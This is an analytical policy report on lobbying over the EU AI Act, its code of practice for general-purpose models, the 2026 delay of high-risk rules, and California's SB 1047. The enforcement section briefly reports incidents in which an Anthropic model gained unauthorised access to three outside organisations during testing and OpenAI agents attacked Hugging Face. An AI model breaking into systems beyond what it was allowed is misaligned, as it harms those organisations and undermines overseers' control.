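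People who followed the negotiation disagreed about who had won. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) called the three governments' joint front "largely successful", because most models had only transparency duties and, by its account, only GPT-4 was above the threshold. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, said at a press briefing during the last round of talks that, if reports of a compromise were right, the three governments' fundamental opposition to binding rules had failed (transcript in Science Media Center Germany, *AI Act*, 2023).

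The order of events mostly supports Hacker. Parliament had accepted lighter duties for ordinary models by 24 October, more than two weeks before the breakdown, so the November revolt cannot have caused that concession. Earlier lobbying, including the June letter, may have contributed, but many governments were uneasy about Parliament's text anyway. The law even became stricter in one respect late in the process, because its computing threshold fell. According to Hacker, Spain had first proposed 10^26 operations, which would probably have excluded GPT-4 and every other model of the time.

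The clearest loss between the autumn drafts and the final Act was regular vetting of the most powerful models by independent auditors. Negotiators were considering this in October, but the final Act has no such routine requirement. The start-ups may have helped to remove it, but so may Microsoft, which had asked governments to delete references to independent experts, and the US government, which had suggested that such experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

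### What the lobbying records show

Corporate Europe Observatory studied the lobbying using freedom of information requests and public meeting registers. Two partners, Observatoire des Multinationales in France and LobbyControl in Germany, investigated the start-ups' dealings with their governments. All three are lobbying watchdogs that want less corporate influence over policy, so their conclusions need to be treated with more caution than the figures they report.

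By the autumn of 2023, senior Commission officials had reported 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 of them with companies or trade associations, twelve with civil society groups and one with academics. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners or their staff. Members of Parliament had reported 277 meetings, 185 of them with industry. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) puts industry's share of the Commission meetings at 86%, but the group's March 2024 article gives 78% for 2023. The later figure may include meetings from the end of the year, though the group doesn't explain the difference.

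These figures mostly cover American companies and their associations. The start-ups had access to national governments. Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Andrulis was also a guest at the cabinet's retreat in August. Mistral met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after its founding, when it had about 20 employees. Representatives of Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also dined with President Emmanuel Macron. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had been able to "say something one week" and hear the state announce a policy based on it the next.

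The records show that the start-ups had access to governments and that the two sides agreed, and for Germany they come fairly close to showing influence. LobbyControl obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha insisted on regulating applications rather than models, which later became the German government's position. But other companies had been making the same argument in Brussels for months. In December 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory attributed the three governments' turnaround to intense lobbying by Big Tech, but three months later it shifted its emphasis to the start-ups, writing that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had "tipped the scales".

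The French reversal is better evidence that the start-ups mattered. France proposed duties for general-purpose systems in 2022, before it had a leading developer to protect, and opposed them in 2023, after it had one. But ChatGPT came out between those dates and made politicians much keener on a domestic AI industry. An internal German economy ministry memo from April 2023 recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because of all the press coverage. Governments that were already this interested in AI might have resisted the rules with little encouragement from start-ups. Without any national developers, though, France and Germany would have had little reason to risk the Act over a rule that mainly burdened American companies.

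### The small companies that wanted duties for model makers

The clearest industry split in 2023 was between companies that made models and some of those that used them. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents about 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies, had already objected when large companies tried to keep general-purpose AI out of the law. Its paper *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* argued that most small developers could not afford to train such models and had to build on other companies' models, and it asked for balanced duties along the whole supply chain.

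By December 2023, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance had taken a sharper position. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, it warned that large, dominant developers would shift responsibility to their customers if allowed to regulate themselves. It wanted these developers to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that a product meets the law before it goes on sale. It suggested defining such developers by computing power, number of end users and number of business users. Compliance would then happen "at the source", it said in a statement quoted in Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023).

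But the alliance only partly sided with Parliament. It welcomed lighter rules for start-ups and medium-sized companies that made foundation models, and its president thought the law should regulate only models that dominated the market. That limit would have burdened Google and OpenAI but spared Mistral and Aleph Alpha. It also suited the alliance's members, who would have received safer models without paying for the checks, unless developers raised their prices.

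The larger trade associations took the opposite view. On 23 November, DIGITALEUROPE and national associations published *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023). DIGITALEUROPE's members include Airbus, Apple, Google and SAP, according to Digital Watch's *Tech giants and digital associations warn EU against overregulation of AI*. The statement's 33 signatories supported the governments that wanted to limit the model rules to transparency. They rejected the upper tier because the idea of a high-impact model "cannot be measured and is not future proof". Four days later, DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023), a statement from several associations, also criticised the model rules and their unclear definitions.

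DIGITALEUROPE also claimed to be defending small companies. It cited an estimate that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put a single AI-enabled product on the market under the Act. But that cost comes from regulating applications, and DIGITALEUROPE wanted the law to concentrate on high-risk applications. If the estimate is right, it seems to support the alliance's position better than DIGITALEUROPE's, because a developer that had already tested its model could save each of its customers some of the work.

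Not every deployer agreed with the alliance. The June letter had support from large European companies that would mostly use AI models, and its initiators included the chairman of Airbus. It warned of disproportionate costs for companies "developing and implementing" the technology. Large manufacturers may have less need for the law to assign responsibility because, unlike most small software companies, they can negotiate contract terms with a model's developer.

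The alliance got part of what it wanted. The final law requires developers to give deployers information about their models and requires the largest developers to test theirs, but it does not require the third-party assessment. The public record does not show that the alliance's lobbying caused any of this, and Parliament wanted duties for developers anyway.

### Were the start-ups right on the merits?

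The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. O made a similar argument at the 2026 hearing, saying that there are no rules for hammers but it is illegal to hit somebody with one. A threshold for computing power applies equally to a model that studies clouds for the weather service and one that a company builds into products for children. O said he would accept heavy obligations for risky uses or for companies with very many users, which is close to what the alliance had proposed.

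Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued at Hacker's press briefing against regulating only the uses of foundation models. She compared a foundation model to a mountain spring that supplies many households. If the water contains lead, she said, it makes little sense to filter it in every house and leave the spring alone. She also thought it strange for developers to say they could not foresee the risks because their models had so many uses, since that would make the technology high-risk by definition.

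Wachter is more convincing than O about flaws that a deployer cannot see or fix, such as bias from the training data or a model's tendency to help users make weapons. O's argument is stronger for harms that depend on context, such as using a chatbot to screen job applicants. The two kinds of rule are compatible, and the final law has both.

The start-ups' other main argument was cost. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records Mensch's testimony that regulation favours large companies because only they can afford to comply. He said Mistral had five people working on compliance, which was manageable for a company of 1,000 but would frighten somebody starting out. Those five deal with privacy and copyright law as well as the AI Act.

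Hacker's reply relied on a study by The Future Society. A top model trained with at least 10^24 operations cost about €60 million to develop, and complying with something like Parliament's text would cost about 1% of that, or €600,000. Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford this, he argued, particularly because the rules required things that good developers already did, such as adversarial testing. He was only partly right about what developers already did. *Byte by byte* cites a Stanford University study that found the main developers largely failed to meet Parliament's requirements, especially on disclosing copyrighted data and energy use.

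The 1% figure also applies only to expensive models. If compliance costs €600,000 whatever the size of the model, it would add 30% to the cost of a model that took €2 million to develop. Mensch's objection is therefore a good one against Parliament's June text, which covered every foundation model, but much weaker against the tiered plan, which reserved the costly duties for models that only rich companies could train. Yet the start-ups and their governments fought hardest in November, when the tiered plan was under discussion.

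Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis called it "fine". Mistral has since grown into a company valued at €12 billion, so the law has not put it out of business. O argues that Mistral's growth proves little because the company had raised hundreds of millions of euros before the Act existed, and he doubts that anyone could have founded it afterwards.

Other European developers did much worse, but the Act probably wasn't the cause. Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025) reported in January that well-financed start-ups in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models, months before the Act's duties for models began to apply in August. By July, Aleph Alpha had moved away from frontier models and was adapting other companies' models for business customers, according to Bertuzzi's *Germany's Aleph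 Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (2025). As a deployer, it now stood to benefit from the duties on model makers that it had fought.

### Mistral's deal with Microsoft

In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote on the Act, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said the talks had taken "some months of work". *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) concluded from this that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules.

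Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. Corporate Europe Observatory cites Bertuzzi's report that people involved in the negotiations had noticed American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". The drop in lobbying is consistent with a secret arrangement, but the American companies may also have seen less need to lobby once two European governments were arguing their case.

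The public evidence does not show that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying. O was campaigning against the model rules by June 2023, at least seven months before the deal. Mistral also had ordinary reasons to want a partner with a great deal of computing power and many business customers. In October, Microsoft was willing to accept the upper tier, but Mistral was not.

Mistral's deal with Microsoft weakens the argument that lighter rules would make Europe less dependent on American technology. French ministers had defended Mistral as a European alternative to companies like Microsoft. If the talks overlapped with the lobbying, Mistral was already arranging to rely on Microsoft's servers while the French government was making that argument in Brussels.

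## What happened to the EU rules after they were adopted?

The final AI Act only outlined the duties on general-purpose models. For example, developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but the Act sets no method. The EU left the details to a code of practice, so companies that had argued in 2023 over whether to regulate models could now argue over how to regulate them. In 2025 European companies also asked the Commission to delay the Act itself. The EU postponed a large part of it in 2026, but not the duties on models.

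### From general duties to a code

Thirteen independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. More than 1,000 participants commented, including developers, small companies, academics and copyright holders, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice by Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025.

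The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models. A developer following them fills in a standard form describing its model and adopts a copyright policy, which includes respecting website owners' machine-readable requests not to copy their content.

The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. They promise to write a safety framework, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI. They also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of learning about it.

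Companies that sign this chapter must also let qualified outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a suitable evaluator. Negotiators had dropped regular vetting by independent auditors from the Act in 2023, and the code brought back a weaker form of it that applies only to signatories.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but the duties it covers are mandatory. Companies that sign can demonstrate compliance by following the code, while others must prove it another way. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission said its enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they kept to the code. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission must also take commitments in a code into account when it sets a fine.

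### What changed between the drafts

The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the experts went through three drafts and missed their planned publication date of May 2025. The second draft, from December 2024, would have required every signatory to the safety chapter to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. In one of the clearest changes, the third draft, from March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider.

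Meta and Google had publicly attacked the code in February. Corporate Europe Observatory complained in April that model developers had been given their own workshops with the experts, while campaign groups had far less opportunity to speak. This is evidence that developers had better access, but it doesn't prove that a company's comment caused the change. The experts could also have thought that discrimination didn't belong in rules about very large-scale harm, particularly since the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, already cover it.

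Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected to making assessment of such risks optional, and the final code partly met their objection, so not every revision weakened the text in the developers' favour. The code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

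### Who signed

The code's first list of signatories had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page on the code, listed 21 full signatories, among them Anthropic and IBM. Some very small companies had disappeared from the list without explanation. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, were not on the list.

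Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta's open-weight models probably don't fully explain its refusal. They may have made some of the code's duties harder to perform, but Mistral and IBM also release such models, and both signed. Meta was also still missing from the list of signatories in September 2026, five months after it released a closed model.

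xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the code were harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions were an overreach. The company therefore accepted the chapter with the most demanding safety duties and rejected two that mostly involve documents and copyright. It still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties by other means.

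Signing the code of practice is weak evidence that a company supports the AI Act. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe. A company that has to comply with the Act anyway may sign because that is the easiest way to comply.

### The campaign for a delay

On 3 July 2025, a week before the code came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover both the duties on general-purpose models, due to apply from August 2025, and the rules for high-risk systems, most of which were due a year later. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, education and law enforcement.

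Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, ruled out any pause the next day. The duties on models took effect on 2 August as planned, and Mistral signed the code despite having asked for the delay.

The Commission later changed its position on the other half of the request. On 19 November 2025, it proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law to simplify the AI Act and lighten the burden on business. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the proposal would delay the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027, depending on when technical standards were ready. Parliament preferred fixed dates, which it said would give companies more certainty. It adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

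Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June, and ministers adopted it the same month. The result, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

| Rule | Before the omnibus | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| **Duties on general-purpose models, including the most capable** | In force since August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | No change |
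| **High-risk uses, such as hiring and education** | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| **High-risk AI in regulated products** | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| **Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content** | August 2026 | Same date, but December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| **Staff training in AI** | Ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support AI literacy |
| **AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material** | No specific ban in the Act | Ban from December 2026 |

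The omnibus does not change Articles 51 to 55, which define general-purpose models with systemic risk and set the developers' duties. It removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a separate legal act, which could have given the code more force. However, it gives the AI Office new powers to supervise most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and to inspect such a company's premises.

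### Why the duties on models survived

The companies' letter asked for two delays, and they got one. The letter may have influenced the Commission, which proposed that delay four months later. But the letter had no visible effect on the duties on models, so any explanation has to account for why only one request succeeded.

Industry support is the least convincing explanation. Most of the largest developers had signed the code, which may have made a delay seem less urgent. But accepting the duties didn't necessarily mean wanting to keep them, and Mistral had openly asked for a pause. The split between Meta and the signatories was over the voluntary code, not whether the duties should continue.

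A better explanation is that the duties on the most capable models apply to very few companies, most of them American. The high-risk rules affect banks, employers, schools and manufacturers in every member state, so many more European companies and governments had a reason to seek relief. But the number of companies affected can't fully explain the difference. The rules on marking AI-generated content also affect many companies, and more than 180 organisations signed a separate code on them, yet the EU gave existing systems only four extra months to comply.

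Officially, the high-risk rules were delayed because the technical standards were late and national governments had been slow to set up their enforcement bodies. There is good evidence for the second problem. Only eight member states had told the Commission about their main contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Model developers, by contrast, had a finished code and a single enforcer in Brussels. The explanation also fits the marking rules, which had a code as well.

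Late technical standards don't explain why the EU softened the duty on staff training, which needed no standard. The EU cited the burden on companies, particularly small ones, for that change, so cost clearly mattered as well. Companies also help to write technical standards, so even the late standards were not entirely independent of the industry.

The Commission had its own reason to protect the duties on models, because it alone enforces them, whereas it shares enforcement of the high-risk rules with national authorities. When it wrote the omnibus proposal, it left these duties out. Parliament or the Council could have added them, but by then the duties were already in force, and suspending them would have been harder to defend than postponing rules that had not yet taken effect.

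The Commission controlled the proposal and a code was already finished, which probably explains most of the difference. The small number of regulated companies made both the control and the code easier to maintain. Little evidence suggests that a split among developers was decisive. The summer's safety incidents cannot explain the outcome either, because OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, after Parliament's final vote.

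### Enforcement at the end of 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to investigate model developers, demand access to their models and fine them. For models released before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The omnibus promises the AI Office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process.

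The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their safety duties. In September, Regnier, who had ruled out a pause the year before, said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

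The first serious test of the rules involved OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories of the code. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

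By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information.

The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that it covers both incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the duties that remained after the omnibus would not cover a model that breaks into another organisation's computers while its developer is still testing it.

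## Why did California's SB 1047 fail when AI companies were divided over it?

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic cautiously favoured the final version, and Elon Musk supported it. Google, Meta, OpenAI, the best-known start-up investors and many trade associations opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The split among developers probably changed parts of the text, but it did little to influence Newsom, who heard from a much larger opposition that had started months earlier.

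### What the bill would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024 with the backing of three campaign groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning, or further training, a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the main threshold's computing power, so the bill targeted the next generation.

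The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. A catch-all clause covered other harms of similar severity.

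Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms and reduce the risk. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and keep records of the tests, and it could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026 it would also have to hire an outside auditor every year. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident to California's attorney general.

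Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in American negligence law. To decide whether a developer had met it, a court would consider the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model just above the threshold, those limits would be about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a company to comply, or sue for damages, which would probably matter more than the penalties after a disaster costing $500 million.

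SB 1047 would have let employees report a dangerous model to the state even if their employer had broken no law. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), the Assembly committee recommended stronger whistleblower protections in June, after current and former staff of OpenAI and Google called for them and journalists revealed that OpenAI made departing employees sign non-disparagement agreements. Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about this part of the bill in their letters to legislators.

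Early versions of SB 1047 would have created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' certifications, accredit auditors and charge fees. The final bill instead gave an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, the job of updating the computing thresholds, writing binding rules for audits and issuing safety guidance. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have to approve these rules. The bill also required cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and it called for a public computing cluster, CalCompute.

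### How the companies lined up

Trade associations were the first to oppose the bill. In a joint letter about the 30 April version, SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, and its allies called the bill's requirements "vague and impractical" and objected to possible criminal penalties. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress had also registered opposition by the committee's hearing on 18 June.

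Meta wrote to Wiener later that month. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, complained that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) reports that Sherman also expected liability to discourage open releases and leave only a handful of models on the market. Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Microsoft also sent a lengthy letter.

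The investors used stronger language. A letter circulated by Y Combinator and signed by more than 130 start-up founders warned that the bill's vague wording could "kill California tech" and that developers might go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The warning about jail was misleading. As The Markup explains, the version under discussion exposed developers to a perjury charge if they lied to the state about a model's design or testing. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry.

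OpenAI and Anthropic sent their main letters on the same day, 21 August, a week before the Assembly voted. OpenAI (2024) headed its letter "OPPOSE", although at least one academic comparison of AI laws from that year lists the company as a supporter. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of their importance to national security and competition with China. He did not mention outside evaluations or incident reports, which the Future of Life Institute lists among OpenAI's objections. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, though Kwon did object to letting state agencies enforce safety protocols, without saying what was wrong with the protocols themselves.

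On 23 July, Anthropic said it could not support the bill as written but would if legislators made a long list of changes. After they made some of these changes, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", and added that it was "not certain of this". Musk, whose company xAI was building its own frontier models, endorsed the bill on 26 August, calling the decision "a tough call", according to KQED.

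The companies' positions also didn't reflect disagreement among their staff. On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

In its July letter, Anthropic said most of the opposition was to provisions that had little to do with preventing catastrophes. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core" and enforce it differently. Under its proposal, companies would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but the state would not decide its contents. If a catastrophe happened partly because a company's protocol fell short of best practice, the company would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

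Anthropic argued that AI developers should have a duty to try to prevent misuse of their models because they can train them to refuse harmful requests. It contrasted them with a laptop manufacturer, which a court would not blame if a terrorist used its laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent that.

Wiener amended the bill when it passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares Anthropic's requests with his list and the final bill.

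| Anthropic's request in July | The bill after the amendments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Civil penalties require harm or an imminent threat; court orders possible earlier | Partly granted |
| Count the quality of a protocol in judging reasonable care | Quality of the protocol is one of four factors | Granted |
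| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | No division, but another agency has its main powers | Partly granted |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the division | Public redacted version; attorney general can see the full one | Mostly granted |
| Remove references to perjury | No perjury clause | Granted |
| Remove the rule requiring uniform prices for models and computing | No pricing rule | Granted |
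| Make testing requirements less rigid | Record specific tests before release, not before training; others must be able to replicate them | Partly granted |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million | Partly granted |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | No mention of either remedy | Partly granted |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Checks remain | Refused |
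| Allow 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | Refused |
| Protect only direct employees who report false statements or breaches of a protocol | Wider protection remains, with simpler procedures for contractors | Mostly refused |
| Drop the catch-all harm clause and exclude military and intelligence operations | Clause remains; no such exclusion | Refused |

The amendments were in one way weaker on penalties than Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic wanted the state to be able to act against a developer that published no protocol or lied about following it. Under the final bill, such a developer might face a court order but would face the main civil penalty only if its conduct had caused harm or an imminent threat.

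Wiener also added duties that Anthropic had not requested. Developers would have had to publish redacted audit reports, auditors would have had to follow binding state rules, and an auditor who knowingly misrepresented a finding could have been fined. The June version of the bill would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. Under the final bill, audits would have started in 2026, but auditors could not have held up a release, and developers would not have had to follow their recommendations.

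The timing suggests that Anthropic had considerable influence, since many of its requests appeared in the bill three weeks later. The strongest evidence is the clause on judging reasonable care, which closely follows the company's suggested wording. Some other changes had several possible causes. Calvin attributes the complaint about pricing to start-ups as well as larger companies. Wiener told an audience at Y Combinator in July that he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division. In June, before Anthropic's letter, he had promised the Assembly committee further work on enforcement, whistleblower protection and the structure of the board.

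### Did the amendments make the bill passable or weaken it?

Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* describes the bill as having left the committee with "a little less teeth" after Anthropic's suggestions. This description seems fair because the bill lost most of its penalties that applied before harm occurred. The bill was about disasters that might kill many people, and a fine afterwards does not help the victims. Liability may also do little to deter a start-up that could not pay for half a billion dollars of damage.

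Anthropic argued for the changes partly by pointing out that its own safety policy, the first in the industry, was less than a year old and had proved ambiguous in many places when the company applied it to a product launch. A state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily have required the wrong tests. This is a reasonable argument for letting developers choose their methods. It is a much weaker argument against fining a company that has no protocol at all, and Anthropic did not use it for that purpose.

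The company also expected the changes to broaden support for the bill, but there is little sign that they did. The Senate passed a stronger version by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the amended bill by 29 to 9 in August. In between, the Appropriations Committee passed the bill along party lines, according to KQED. Comparing the two Senate votes is not quite fair, because most of the campaign against the bill took place after May, and more Democrats might have withdrawn their support without the amendments.

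The amendments did not persuade the bill's organised opponents either. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members on 23 August, said that no clarification could fix a bill that was "broken at its core". R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a joint letter with seven other organisations including Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, added the complaint that legislators had reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study. On 30 August, SIIA asked for a veto.

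Wiener gave up most of the bill's power to penalise developers before harm occurred and got one hesitant endorsement in return. But several of the changes did not weaken the bill's safety protections. The dropped requirement for uniform computing prices had no obvious connection with catastrophes, and the new requirement to publish safety protocols would have let outsiders compare them.

### Would the bill only have protected the largest companies?

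Many opponents said the bill would entrench the market leaders. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, warned in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would further concentrate AI in a few large companies. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, saw a danger of "cementing into place the existing dominance" of those companies. Meta, though one of the largest companies in the industry, made a similar argument on behalf of start-ups.

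Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta all lobbied against the bill, which suggests that these leading companies did not expect it to favor them. Anthropic and xAI, the two developers that came closest to supporting it, were challengers at the time, and the bill would have bound them too. It placed no duties on start-ups below its cost threshold.

Anthropic may still have expected the bill to give it an advantage. It had applied its safety policy to two product launches and called the bill's burden "feasible" for companies like itself, while noting that some developers had no such policy. A law that made those developers catch up would have burdened them more than Anthropic. But Google and OpenAI had comparable policies and opposed the bill anyway, so already having such a policy was not enough to make a company support it.

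The AI Alliance made a narrower version of the charge that is harder to dismiss. It argued that start-ups would come to depend on closed models if liability stopped companies like Meta from releasing open ones. The August amendments reduced this risk, for instance by clarifying that a developer was not responsible if its model had given no material help to whoever caused the harm. But a developer could still face a claim if its model did give material help, even after strangers had modified it.

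Lofgren and Eshoo also warned that a law binding only a few firms gives those firms a strong interest in controlling the regulator. The bill reserved one seat on the board for someone from the AI industry but barred all members from having a financial interest in any company the board supervised. This ban would have prevented the most blatant conflicts of interest, but not lobbying.

The effect on competition would therefore have depended mainly on how open-weight developers reacted, which nobody could know in 2024. The charge is a poor explanation of why companies took the sides they did, because most of the large developers acted as if they were trying to avoid a cost.

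### The legislature and the letters from Congress

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 on 28 August, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate approved the changes the next day. Another copy of the encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, gives slightly different totals of 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, perhaps because California legislators can change or add votes after a roll call.

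Newsom had signalled his doubts in May, two months before Anthropic took a position on the bill. At a symposium that month, he said California had an obligation to lead on AI, but warned that if the state chased "a shiny object" and regulated too much, it could end up in "a perilous position".

Democrats in Congress then gave Governor Newsom reasons to veto the bill. In a letter to Wiener dated 7 August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, argued that the science of testing AI models was too immature to support legal duties (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills. She thought this one concentrated on hypothetical disasters and neglected known problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. She also predicted that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer had to be able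 to switch off. This objection is strange because developers of closed models can already switch them off.

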